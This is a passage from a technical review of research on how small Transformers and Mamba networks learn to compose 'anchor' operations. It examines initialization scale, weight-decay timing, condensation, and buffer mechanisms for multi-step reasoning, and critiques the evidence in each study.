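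This is the best internal evidence in the study that the network handles anchors one at a time. It also differs from the outputs of the earlier ten-layer network, which applied the first anchor's operation twice at that position. With doubled operations, 30 and anchor 1 would give 40, while 34 and anchor 2 would give 36, so their vectors probably wouldn't match. But the comparison can't show that the intermediate value is 35, because the vectors would also match if the network added the same constant in every first step.

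All of this evidence is descriptive, because the researchers measured attention weights and vectors in trained networks but didn't change them to see whether the answers changed. One could replace the last position's row after the first layer with the same row from a sequence with anchors 1 and 2. In the network that ignores order, this row should contain the identity of the pair, so the answer for 50, 4, 3 should change from 44 to 56. In the network that composes, the row should contain nothing about the anchors yet, so the answer should stay at 40. The 2025 extension does remove information from the attention step, and the next section discusses it with the other effects of training settings.

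### Similar vectors for equal answers

The two networks also represented inputs with equal answers differently at the last position, just before the final feed-forward part. For example, the key item 36 with anchors 3 and 3 has the answer 32, and so does 30 with anchors 2 and 2. The vectors for two such inputs were nearly parallel in the network that composes but had low similarity in the network that ignores order.

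Zhang and colleagues conclude that the final feed-forward part does less in the network that composes than in the one that ignores order. In the network that composes, the answer has essentially been computed already, and this part only converts each answer's direction into the right token. With key items from 20 to 99, there are 106 possible answers, from 4 to 109. In the network that ignores order, this part must map each of up to 800 combinations of unordered pair and key item to its answer separately.

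The comparison covers only key items from 30 to 40 and two pairings, (3, 3) with (2, 2) and (1, 2) with (1, 3). It also assumes that the noise items and the position of the key item have little effect on the vectors. More importantly, parallel vectors don't establish composition. A network could store a total for each unordered pair and add it to a well-ordered representation of the key item. Its vectors would then be parallel for equal answers, but it would still answer 44. The vectors can be used to tell whether a network calculates an answer or looks it up. The evidence that the two networks also treat the missing pair differently comes from their outputs.

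### Ordered embeddings

In a t-SNE plot of the trained embeddings from the network with small starting weights, the numbers form clear sequences that go up in steps of 3 in one direction and steps of 4 in another. The embeddings from the network with large starting weights show no such order.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the steps come from the operations. Anchor 1 adds 4 more than anchor 2, and anchor 2 adds 3 more than anchor 3. The other differences, 6, 7, 9 and 13, are sums of 3s and 4s. These differences would matter because 30 after anchor 1 and 34 after anchor 2 lead to the same answer, whatever the second anchor is (the exception doesn't apply here). Training therefore relates each number to the numbers 3 and 4 above it, but nothing in the training data relates 30 directly to 31.

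Choosing operations with other differences could test this. With x + 7, x + 2 and x, the steps should become 5 and 2. The earlier attention experiment was convincing because the length of the attention shift followed the distance between anchor and key item, but the study has no equivalent test for the embeddings. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) reports a related finding about the anchors themselves, that the similarity between the embeddings of two anchors falls as the difference between them grows.

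An ordered embedding makes addition easier, so it may help a network compose. But it could equally be a result of composing, because ordering the numbers is useful to a network that adds contributions but not to one that looks up answers. The plots show only the end of training, so they can't be used to determine which came first.

### Condensed weights

Each column of the first layer's query matrix determines how one neuron (one entry of the query) responds to the incoming row. Two neurons with parallel columns respond to the same feature and differ only in strength. Condensation occurs when many neurons cluster along a few directions. A layer whose 200 neurons pointed in only five directions could do little more than a layer with five neurons, so condensation makes a network simpler than its size suggests.

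Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of neurons. The neurons had condensed into a few directions in the two-layer network that composes, but showed no obvious condensation in the one that ignores order. Across two to six layers and values of γ from 0.3 to 0.7, condensation increased with smaller starting weights. In the plots for these networks, they placed neurons with a similarity above 0.7 next to each other, which makes the groups easier to see but doesn't change the similarities.

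The singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, showed the same tendency. With small starting weights, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. The caption of the figure showing this gives γ = 0.5 for small weights and γ = 0.8 for large ones, which is the reverse of the paper's definition and list of settings. During training, the largest direction of variation in the embeddings grew first and the others followed, until the network could fit the data. This agrees with the idea that a network with small starting weights adds complexity only as fitting the data requires it.

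The 2025 extension by Zhang and colleagues summarizes the complexity of a matrix as its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. The stable rank fell steadily from networks that memorize to networks that compose. But Ali found that more condensation isn't always better. Ali used the participation ratio of the singular values σᵢ,

(Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²,

which is 1 if a single direction dominates and 64 if all directions in these networks are equally strong. In 40 runs with the same initialization scale and five levels of weight decay, Ali measured this ratio in the value matrices after a fifth of the training and compared it with the final accuracy on missing pairs:

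| Average participation ratio | Average accuracy on missing pairs |
|---|---|
| 42.4 | 14% |
| 38.2 | 68% |
| 32.5 | 93% |
| 25.6 | 28% |
| 21.6 | 11% |

Networks composed well only at intermediate levels of condensation. The most condensed ones did as badly as the least condensed. A network evidently needs enough independent directions to represent the operations, so extreme condensation leaves it too simple for the task.

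These results don't contradict the plots by Zhang and colleagues, who varied the starting weights, examined the query matrix and measured it after training. But they do show that condensation alone isn't enough to conclude that a network has learned composition. It's also uncertain whether condensation helps cause composition, since the initialization scale could produce both independently. Researchers could test this by forcing groups of neurons in a network with large starting weights to share the same direction throughout training. If condensation is a cause, some of these networks should output 40 instead of 44.

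## Initialization, weight decay and timing: which solution training reaches

Whether a Transformer learns to compose two anchors depends partly on settings unrelated to the training data, including the size of the starting weights and weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. Zhang and colleagues found that small starting weights and strong decay favour composition. Ali found, on a different task, that moderate values of both work best, and that the same amount of decay can succeed or fail depending on when it acts.

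### Three phases

In their 2025 extension, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten layers and ten heads per layer on 900,000 sequences. The anchors stood for the same four additions as in the initialization study, but the training data left out both (3, 4) and (4, 3). The researchers kept weight decay at 0.01 and varied the initialization rate γ, for which a larger value means smaller weights. They sorted the results into three phases:

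| Phase | Starting weights | New inputs for trained pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Poor | Poor |
| 2 | Medium | Good | Poor |
| 3 | Small | Good | Good |

In a smaller network with two layers and one head, γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave one example of each phase. Increasing the weight decay moved networks towards phase 3, as did smaller starting weights. These results are averages over three runs, so they avoid the main weakness of the earlier maps, which showed the best of nine learning rates. The phase boundaries still depend on the chosen accuracy thresholds. "Good" on trained pairs means at least 90% accuracy, but in one analysis a network needed only 50% on the missing pairs to count as phase 3.

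The commutativity check described earlier, which swaps anchors 3 and 4, splits phase 2 networks into two groups. One group treats the two orders differently, and the other, which appears at smaller starting weights, treats them alike. The researchers set the threshold at 70% of outputs unchanged. The check can't distinguish the second group from phase 3 networks, because the correct answers phase 3 networks give are also the same in both orders.

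### Masking the key item and the second anchor

To find out how the phases differ internally, Zhang and colleagues blocked one token's information in the two-layer network's attention step. They let the network compute its attention weights as usual, set the weights that carry that information towards the output to zero, and ran the rest of the calculation. Because they did this after the softmax, the remaining weights did not increase to compensate.

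With the key item masked, only the anchors and the noise items can influence the output. The researchers plotted the output vectors for 50 sequences per anchor pair. In phase 1, the points for different pairs overlapped, as expected from a network that stores individual cases. In phase 2 with larger weights, every ordered pair had its own cluster, so (3, 4) was separate from (4, 3). With smaller weights, the two orders shared a cluster. The plots agree with the commutativity check, which uses only the network's answers.

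Masking the second anchor instead leaves the key item and the first anchor. In phase 3, but mostly not in phase 2, the masked network produced similar output vectors for inputs that should give the same result after the first step, such as 30 with anchor 1 and 34 with anchor 2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the phase 3 network calculates step by step, but a network that adds up separate contributions would pass the same test, since removing the second contribution leaves the key item plus the first. A sequence without a second anchor is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be partly accidental. The same mask would be more informative in a network trained on reshufflings, where adding up two contributions doesn't give the answer.

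### A prediction about training speed

If networks with small starting weights fit the data anchor by anchor, totals that break the rule should slow them down. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the totals of up to six unordered pairs, giving both orders of each pair the same wrong total, and ran nine trials per setting. Networks with γ = 0.8 needed more passes through the data as more totals broke the rule. Networks with γ = 0.5 needed about the same number throughout, which makes sense if they store one total per unordered pair, because a wrong total is no harder to store than a right one.

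In a further experiment, only (1, 2) and (2, 1) had a wrong total. The small-weight network was slow to learn these two pairs, but also (1, 1) and (2, 2), whose totals were correct. A short calculation accounts for this. Suppose a network can only add one number for each first anchor and one for each second anchor, and the wrong total is off by δ. The numbers that minimize the squared error over all sixteen pairs then leave these errors:

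| Pairs | Size of the remaining error |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 5δ/8 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 3δ/8 |
| The other twelve | δ/8 |

The four slow pairs are the four with the largest errors. This is better evidence for separate contributions than the similarity of masked vectors, because it is based on how hard the pairs are to learn and doesn't depend on interpreting the network's internal representations.

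### Why small starting weights may help

*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* offers an explanation based on the first moments of training. A network with very small weights gives all V tokens in its vocabulary nearly the same probability, 1/V. Each training sequence then raises the score of its own answer and lowers all the others equally. In a simple network that adds up the embeddings and passes the sum through a feed-forward part, the embedding w of a token s changes at the rate

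dw/dt = r (P − 1/V) B.

Here r measures how often s occurs in the training data, and P lists how often each answer occurs in the sequences that contain s. The matrix B is the same for every token. The formula for a one-layer Transformer has the same form. Early in training, therefore, the data separate two equally common tokens only if their answers are distributed differently.

The answers for an anchor that adds 20 average nine higher than those for an anchor that adds 11, so the two embeddings soon separate. The paper compares such anchors with ten others whose answers the researchers drew at random for each combination of key item and anchor pair. The random answers all came from one range, so the ten anchors had nearly the same distribution of answers and the network had difficulty telling them apart. With γ = 0.8, a two-layer Transformer learned the additions, including two missing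 pairs, much faster than the random answers. With γ = 0.3, it learned both kinds of training data at the same speed and made no progress on the missing pairs.

In another experiment, the researchers again drew the answers at random, but from a range that depended on the anchors. The network learned these much faster than random answers from a common range, though neither set followed a rule. So small weights favor any token with distinctive answers, not just those that follow a rule. For additions, this means the network learns early to order the anchors by the amount they add, which helps it compose them. But the formula holds only at the start of training, in the limit of tiny weights and unlimited data, and doesn't show that training must end in composition.

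### Reshufflings instead of additions

Ali's task has eight anchors, each standing for a fixed random permutation of the keys 0 to 15. A sequence contains only a key item and two anchors, without noise. Training uses 45 of the 64 ordered anchor pairs, each with all 16 keys, for a total of 720 sequences. The test uses the other 19 pairs. The network has two layers with two heads each.

When anchors reshuffle keys, the order in which they are applied can change the answer. Suppose there are three keys, anchor p swaps 1 and 2, and anchor q swaps 2 and 3. Starting from 1, applying p gives 2 and then applying q gives 3. In the reverse order, q leaves 1 unchanged and p turns it into 2. For two independent random reshufflings of sixteen keys, the two orders agree by chance on about one key in fifteen on average. A network that copied the answer for the same two anchors in reverse order would get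 about 7% of the answers right, compared with 100% if the anchors were additions.

Because training covers every key for every trained pair, this design leaves no inputs for testing generalization on data. A network that fails on the missing pairs could belong to phase 1 or phase 2, and Ali's scores don't distinguish the two.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the missing pairs was only 13–17% at every starting scale, so small starting weights alone were evidently not enough. Ali calls that accuracy chance, though guessing among sixteen keys would give 6%. Constant weight decay of 0.0003 or 0.001 worked best, and 0.003 or more brought accuracy back down to the same low level except with the smaller starting weights.

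### The same amount of decay at different times

Ali then switched decay on for only part of a run of 20,000 steps. A decay of 0.004 for 5,000 steps adds up to the same amount as 0.001 for the whole run, and so does 0.01 for 2,000 steps. Each result is an average of three runs:

| When decay was on | Strength | Accuracy on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 15% |
| Throughout | 0.001 | 91% |
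| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 74% |
| 2,000 steps, early | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2,000 steps, middle | 0.01 | 85% |
| 2,000 steps, late | 0.01 | 50% |

The total amount of decay doesn't determine the result. But the 93% and 91% figures are imprecise. In a later comparison with the same published settings, constant decay averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points over three runs. That variation is far too small to explain the difference between 15% and 93%.

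Ali describes a critical window, a limited period of training in which weight decay determines whether the model memorizes or composes. In the data, this window has a sharp start but no sharp end. According to the paper's introduction, applying weight decay in the last quarter of training gives chance-level accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 74%.

Accuracy depends sharply on when the 5,000-step window starts. When Ali moved the start from step 0 to step 100, average accuracy rose from 15% to 61%, with large differences between runs. Starting at step 400 gave 93%. Ali equates the first 500 steps with fewer than 40 batches of data, which can't be right, because every step uses one batch. With 128 sequences in a batch, even 100 steps amount to about 18 passes through the training set.

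Early decay also did worse in other networks. With four layers, three windows in the middle of training averaged about 50%, compared with 10% for early decay and 15% for constant decay. The nine runs with middle windows varied widely, with four reaching at least 65% and two staying below 20%. Ali also replaced AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The middle window then gave 99%, constant decay 52% and early decay 32%.

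### Useless or harmful?

Ali concludes that weight decay in the first quarter of training "does literally nothing", but the sharp difference between two overlapping windows suggests another possibility. Decay from step 0 to 5,000 fails, while decay from step 400 to 5,400 succeeds, although the two windows share 4,600 steps. Either decay in the first 400 steps does lasting damage, or decay between steps 5,000 and 5,400 is decisive.

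The results for constant decay suggest that the early window's decay does damage. At this starting scale, constant decay of 0.001 works well but 0.003 fails, and the early window uses 0.004. Decay that strong may prevent the network from ever starting to form the structure it needs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because constant decay of 0.003 lasts until the end of training and may do its harm later.

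Two runs would help to settle this. The first would apply weight decay of 0.004 from step 0 to 5,400. If it failed, decay during the first 400 steps would be the cause, and if it succeeded, decay during the last 400 would be what made the difference. The second would apply a weaker decay of 0.001 from step 0 to 5,000, which would show whether early decay is harmful only when it is strong.

### The two-timescale theory

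Ali's explanation is that networks memorize quickly and learn to compose slowly, and that decay in between removes the memorized answers. The theory uses a simplified network whose output for key k and anchors i and j is

M_ij e_k + (u_jᵀ W₂ u_i) W₁ e_k.

The vectors e_k and u_i represent the key and the anchor. The first term has a separate matrix M_ij for each pair and can store any set of answers. The second term represents composition and uses two matrices, W₁ and W₂, that all pairs share.

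The speeds differ because W₁ and W₂ multiply each other. When W₂ is small, a change in W₁ has little effect on the output, so the gradient for W₁ is small. In the theory, the shared term is learned more slowly than the stored answers by a factor of d/γ², where d is the width of the network and Ali's γ is proportional to the size of the starting weights. With d = 64, the factor is 100 for γ = 0.8 and 256 for γ = 0.5. Once the network has memorized the training data, the gradient no longer maintains the stored answers, and weight decay shrinks them. Errors then reappear, and the shared term can grow to correct them. The shared term takes longer to learn when the starting weights are smaller, so more runs should end before it is fully learned.

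This account has a serious flaw because the second term, which represents composition in the simplified network, can't compose the reshufflings. The expression in brackets is a single number, so for a given key the term always produces the same vector, W₁e_k, scaled by a number that depends on the pair. If the highest-scoring key is the answer, the term can give at most two different answers per key, one when that number is positive and one when it is negative, but the task requires up to sixteen.

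The theory also does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. It predicts that decay has no effect if it stops before the critical window opens, which Ali estimates happens between steps 200 and 500. The early decay that failed lasted until step 5,000, so most of it fell inside the predicted window. The theory also predicts that decay has no effect after the window closes, which conflicts with the 74% result for decay in the last quarter.

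The strength of the decay is another difficulty. In the published update rule, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. Over the window's 5,000 steps, these fractions total 0.003 × 0.004 × 5,000 = 0.06, which would reduce the weights by about 6% if nothing else changed them. The theory requires the stored answers to shrink by more than half. With SGD, whose learning rate was 0.1, the total is 2, which would reduce the weights by 86%. Either the AdamW runs used much stronger decay than the formula implies, or the theory's mechanism didn't produce their results. The general idea that decay pushes a network from stored answers towards a rule that needs smaller weights doesn't depend on these equations and may still be right.

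### Modular arithmetic

Ali found no critical window in addition modulo 67, where sums wrap around at 67, so 60 + 10 gives 3. Networks trained on part of the addition table often answer the training examples correctly long before they generalize to the rest, a delay called grokking. With constant weight decay, Ali's network reached 95% accuracy on new sums at about step 700. With weight decay applied only between 10% and 60% of the way through training, it took about 3,500 steps.

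But this was the only window tested. If these runs lasted 15,000 to 20,000 steps like the others, decay began at step 1,500 or 2,000, after the network with constant decay had generalized. A window from step 100 to step 600 might have worked just as well. The decay strength, 0.01, was also the lowest of the five that Ali compared, so the best constant value may be below 0.01.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give a reason to expect some delay. In their theory, decay prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, and the small remaining error keeps changing its internal features until they suit the task. The time this takes is proportional to

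1 / (learning rate × decay strength).

They confirmed this relation for modular addition in a fully connected network and in a one-layer Transformer. Under this relation, steps without decay contribute little or nothing to the process, so starting decay late delays it. Pracher and colleagues also found that decay beyond a certain strength prevents generalization, and that still stronger decay prevents the network from fitting the training data. Both tasks therefore have a limited range of useful decay strengths.

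### Moderate or small starting weights?

Ali challenges the advice to start with small weights. With a well-placed decay window, all 12 runs at γ = 1.1 scored above 50% on the missing pairs, averaging 97%. All 12 runs at γ = 0.7 also did, averaging 85%. At γ = 0.5 only 8 of 12 did, the average was 64%, and the four failures scored between 18% and 27%. Twelve runs per setting are better than three but still few. If four failures fell at random among the 24 runs at γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.1, all four would be at γ = 0.5 about 5% of the time.

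The comparison with Zhang and colleagues requires a conversion, because the two γs mean different things. For a matrix with d inputs, Ali's standard deviation is γ/√d, whereas theirs is d^(−γ). Setting the two equal gives

γ(Zhang) = 1/2 − ln γ(Ali) / ln d.

Most of the matrices in Ali's network have 64 inputs, which gives these values:

| Ali's γ | Standard deviation | γ on the scale of Zhang and colleagues |
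|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.67 |

The conversion depends on the number of inputs, so no single exponent describes the whole network exactly. For the feed-forward matrix with 256 inputs, Ali's 0.5 corresponds to 0.63 instead of 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues examined two-layer networks at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the ranges overlap, but Ali's runs with decay windows cover only the middle of Zhang's range. A common default is 0.5 on Zhang's scale and 1 on Ali's, so Ali's smallest weights are half the default size. At the same width, an exponent of 0.8 would make the weights 0.29 times the default size. Ali's window experiments therefore did not test weights as small as those in the two-layer network that reached phase 3.

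Some disagreement remains after the conversion. Between about 0.5 and 0.67, smaller weights made composition less reliable in Ali's runs, while the results of Zhang and colleagues point the other way. Yet the experiments differ in much else:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ali |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Four additions | Eight random reshufflings |
| Noise items per sequence | Six | None |
| Training sequences | 900,000 | 720 |
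| Weight updates | About 92,000 | 20,000 |
| Layers and heads per layer | 10 and 10, or 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The operations are a likely cause of the disagreement. Two reshufflings in a row produce each of the sixteen keys exactly once, whichever anchors are involved. All eight anchors therefore have the same distribution of answers, so under the formula in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, their embeddings should not separate at first. These anchors resemble that paper's anchors with random answers, which networks with small initial weights were slow to learn. Small initial weights may therefore help early in learning additions but only slow the learning of reshufflings.

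Nobody has tested this explanation. One could do so by training Ali's network on additions at the same starting scales, or the networks of Zhang and colleagues on reshufflings. One would also need to rule out two simpler causes. Runs with small weights may need more than 20,000 steps, and they may need a different weight decay, since Ali chose 0.004 for γ = 0.8 and used it at every scale.

### When the layers start at different scales

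Both sides of this dispute scale all layers together, but the balance between layers can matter as much as the overall scale. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer Transformers to sort sequences of 16 numbers. Some of the networks needed attention in both layers, while others sorted just as well when the researchers removed it from the second.

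When the initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both layers. All 100 did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights also has larger gradients and so develops first. If the first layer develops first, it may solve the task before the second has learned anything useful.

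Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that low complexity leads to better generalization. In the sorting task, however, the more complex networks, which used both layers, could sort much longer sequences than they were trained on, while the simpler ones could not. Longer sequences contain more numbers that are close together, which the simpler solution handles badly. When the task was to find the smallest number in a sequence, the simpler networks generalized better.

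## Extending the tests to Mamba and to chains of several steps

Mamba, a network design without attention, tends to compose two anchors even where many Transformers copy the answer from the mirror-image pair. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* tested it on the task with the deliberately wrong total, in which (3, 4) subtracts 6 instead of 10 and (4, 3) never occurs in training. With small starting weights, Mamba answered x − 10 for (4, 3) at almost every depth. With large ones, it followed neither rule. Transformers answer x − 6 in a middle range of starting weights, but Mamba showed no clear equivalent of that range.

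The Shanghai group has also built tasks that chain several look-ups, such as 42 → 57 → 23. Transformers can learn these tasks when the facts are in the input, but have much more trouble when the facts are in their weights.

### How Mamba processes a sequence

A Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. It first applies a convolution, which mixes each row with the three before it using separate weights for each of the four places, followed by a nonlinear function. A state space model (SSM) then carries a running summary along the sequence. Each position adds to this summary and reads from it, and older content fades at a rate that depends on the input. One can write the effect of the SSM as a table of weights from earlier to later positions, much like attention weights without the softmax. Computation grows linearly with sequence length for the SSM and quadratically for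 attention. Standard Mamba has no position vectors and no separate feed-forward part.

### Which part carries the anchors

Two interventions suggest that Mamba solves the anchor task mainly through its convolution. In the first, the researchers zeroed the SSM's weights from the key item and the anchors to all later positions, and the outputs hardly changed. In the second, they copied the post-convolution rows of a sequence with the anchors (4, 3) into the later positions of a sequence that differed only in its anchors. Nearly all outputs changed to the answer for (4, 3). They used 480 sequences for each anchor pair.

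The interventions establish that information leaves the key item and the anchors through the convolution. The conclusion that the SSM "does not function" in this task goes slightly too far. The convolution at the position just after the second anchor covers the key item, both anchors and that position itself. The SSM could still carry the combined information from there to the end, because the first intervention blocked only links that start at the key item or an anchor. A two-layer network would even need the SSM to do this when the key item is in position 1 of an eight-token sequence, because the key item is then seven places from the end and two convolutions reach back only six.

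### Why a convolution separates the two orders

If v₁ to v₄ are four neighbouring rows, the convolution computes

c₁∘v₁ + c₂∘v₂ + c₃∘v₃ + c₄∘v₄ + β,

where each c is a list of weights, ∘ multiplies entry by entry and β is a constant. When v₂ and v₃ represent anchors 4 and 3, swapping them changes the result unless c₂ and c₃ are equal. In the trained networks, the four lists were nearly perpendicular to one another, as they had been at the start. The two orders of a pair therefore look quite different to the rest of the network.

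To test this explanation, the researchers set all the convolution's weights to 1 in a five-layer network that had learned to compose. The network then leaned towards x − 6. But with equal weights the sum is the same for both orders, so this change comes close to building the symmetric answer into the network. Inserting a convolution before a Transformer's attention is a better test. The modified Transformer failed with large starting weights and otherwise preferred composition. (One sentence in the paper calls the second outcome symmetric, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a slip.)

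A two-layer Mamba with γ = 0.5 followed neither rule, but it learned the symmetric solution once the researchers added position vectors, even though its convolution still treated the two orders differently. An asymmetric convolution therefore makes the symmetric solution harder to reach but not impossible, and the lack of position information contributes to the difficulty.

### Tasks that require symmetry

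A network that composes might not need to learn the symmetric solution, so the researchers designed a task in which composition cannot work. The task has five anchors and twenty ordered pairs of different anchors, and both orders of a pair have the same total. Half of the totals come from one set of operations and half from another. The first set's totals determine a number for each anchor, but the second set's totals contradict those numbers.

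Mamba trained on every pair except (4, 3). It reached 100% on new inputs for (3, 4) but failed on (4, 3). This happened at every depth from two to six layers, with three random seeds at each depth. Mamba evidently learned the ordered pairs separately. The study gives only Mamba's results on this task, so it doesn't establish that a Transformer would do better.

A task about reversed sequences compares Mamba and the Transformer directly. The program picks three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37, and lists five of their six possible orders. After some filler, it adds one of the five in reverse. The model must give the unreversed version's position in the list. The filler is long enough that Mamba's convolutions alone cannot reach the list.

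Mamba reached 100% accuracy on its training data but did no better than guessing on new sequences, in nearly every combination of two to five layers and six initialization scales. A two-layer Transformer solved the task. The researchers then added position vectors to Mamba and a direct connection that bypasses the convolution, so that the SSM could also use the rows before the convolution mixed them. The modified Mamba did better than the Transformer.

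This is good evidence that the SSM itself can match reversed sequences. It is weaker evidence about the convolution, because the researchers tested the bypass and the position vectors together and write that the position vectors also played a significant role. Separating the effects would require testing one network with only the bypass and another with only the position vectors.

### Are the comparisons fair?

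For the reversed sequences, the researchers matched the two designs closely. Both had a width of 128, one head per layer and the same activation function, and both trained on the same sequences with the same learning-rate schedule. The researchers adjusted the Transformer's feed-forward part to keep the number of parameters comparable. As in the comparison with LSTMs, a shared schedule may suit one design better than the other, but it would hardly explain perfect accuracy in training and accuracy no better than guessing on the test.

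The evidence on the anchor task is much less even. For the unmodified Transformer, the study relies on the earlier initialization study, which used a different set-up:

| | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 | 400 |
| Sequence length | 8 | 9 |
| Sequences | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Weight updates | About 26,000 | About 92,000 |
| Reported accuracy | Average of three runs | Best of nine learning rates, averaged over three seeds |

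The initial weight scales also differ at the same γ, since γ is an exponent of the width. At width 32, γ = 1 makes the weights 0.18 times the common default. A network of width 400 reaches the same proportion at γ = 0.79. The two maps can't be compared point by point, and comparing the boundaries between their regions tells us little. The general preference for composition is better supported, because adding the convolution to a Transformer had a similar effect.

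### Following a chain inside the input

The sequence (57, 23, 42, 57, 42) contains two facts, 57 → 23 and 42 → 57, followed by a starting point, 42. Two steps from 42 lead to 57 and then to 23, so the answer is 23. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how Transformers solve such tasks in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*. Anchor functions were one inspiration for the tasks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem*.

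A three-layer network can solve the example as follows:

| Layer | What attention does | Numbers in the last row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the first number of each fact into the row of the second | 42 |
| 2 | Copies the row of the fact that starts with 42 | 42, 57 |
| 3 | Copies the row of the fact that starts with 57 | 42, 57, 23 |

The first layer does much the same thing as the shift in the identity task. The later layers match a number in the last row with the first number of a fact, as an induction head does.

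The last row now contains three numbers, and the network has to use the right one at each step. Attention multiplies whatever it copies by a matrix, while the residual connection leaves the existing content alone. Writing [42] for the embedding of 42, the last row includes the terms

[42] + [57]W₂ + [23]W₃,

where W₂ and W₃ are the matrices of the second and third layers. Wang and colleagues call these matrices buffers, because each puts its number into a different form. A later layer can pick out one number by reversing the corresponding matrix.

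They prove that this works when the embeddings and matrices are random. Suppose two rows x and y each contain n vectors, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, stored under the matrices W₁ to Wₙ. Then

xWᵢᵀWⱼyᵀ = aᵢ·bⱼ + an error of order n/√d,

where d is the width of the network. The product aᵢ·bⱼ is about 1 if the two vectors represent the same number and about 0 if they don't. With three numbers and a width of 400, n/√d is 0.15, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

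### What supports the buffer mechanism

The researchers trained a three-layer network on 200,000 two-step sequences. No pair of numbers that formed a fact in the test formed one in training, so the network couldn't answer from stored facts. It scored 100% on the test, and over 82% when the intermediate number had never occurred in training and so still had a random embedding. Doing this well on such a demanding test of outputs makes it very unlikely that the network learned a separate rule for each number. It must be able to match any number with another copy of itself.

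The evidence for this particular mechanism is mostly correlational. If the network matches numbers in this way, the product of the matrices along the path should be close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the trained weights, and it became stronger as accuracy rose. Their main calculation leaves out the feed-forward parts, but the pattern persisted in most cases when they included them.

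They also built an eight-layer network by hand, with a width of 10,000, that followed seven-step chains without training. This proves that buffers are sufficient, but a trained network might use something else. A more direct test would be to change the last row between layers. In a sequence that also contains the fact 61 → 35, replacing [57]W₂ with [61]W₂ after the second layer should change the answer from 23 to 35.

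A change to the training method also supports the theory. An ordinary three-layer network trained on only 30,000 sequences failed to generalize. The researchers added a fixed random matrix to each layer's value matrices and the same matrix to the next layer's query and key matrices, with six trainable numbers to set the strengths. This gives the network a ready-made extra buffer. With suitable starting values for those six numbers, the network generalized much better. Adding identity matrices, which helps with one-step tasks, made no difference. The theory predicts this, because an identity matrix would put the copied number in the same form as the number already in the row. With the random matrices, GPT-2 also needed 75% less training on a set of three-step logic questions.

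A network that writes out intermediate results doesn't need extra layers and buffers. Once 57 is in the sequence, the network can start from it and repeat the same one-step look-up. According to Wang and colleagues, two layers are then enough for a chain of any length.

### How many steps fit into a few layers

A network that takes one step per layer after the first would need four layers for three steps. But other positions can join facts together while the last position is still looking up its first one. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how far this can go. Under their rules, information passes from one row to a later one only if the two contain a common number or have matching positions. The greatest number of steps S for a network with L layers then satisfies

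2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ S ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1)/2.

Two layers allow one step, three layers allow three or four, and four layers allow seven to thirteen. The lower number in each range is possible with the facts in any order, while the upper number requires a favourable order.

The order of the facts in the sequence matters, as the chain 31 → 59 → 67 → 74 → 42 shows. After two layers, the last position has followed the chain from 31 to 59. It can reach 42 in the third layer only if a single row already contains every step from 59 to 42. Only the row for 67 → 74 can have collected both neighboring facts, 59 → 67 and 74 → 42, by then, and the mask allows this only if both came before 67 → 74 in the sequence. Otherwise the last position gets no further than 74.

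Single-head networks came close to these limits:

| Layers | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 25.1% |

The best evidence for the theory comes from within the four-step test, where accuracy was about 90% when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. The same network produced both results, so a lack of training or capacity can't explain the gap. If the facts are in random order, the third comes after the other two in a third of all sequences, and overall accuracy should be about 43%. That is close to the reported 46.1%, although the paper's appendix puts the figure at 35–40%.

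The drop from four steps to five is harder to interpret. It agrees with the theory, but a five-step task may also be harder to learn. 25% is still far above chance for a guess among 81 numbers, so the network was still narrowing down the candidates.

Tian and colleagues also removed individual attention links and residual connections from correctly answered examples to see which removals changed the output. The essential links followed the predicted path in a favourable order but formed no clear pattern in an unfavourable one. The published comparison for this intervention covers only one pair of examples.

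In practice, width can limit a network more than depth does. On chains of three steps, three-layer networks scored 11.9% at width 128, 72.2% at width 256 and 99.6% at width 512, while a four-layer network got close to 100% at width 128. Joining facts in parallel puts more numbers into each row, and a narrow row can't keep them apart. The error term in the buffer calculation also grows when more numbers share a narrow row.

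### When the facts are in the weights

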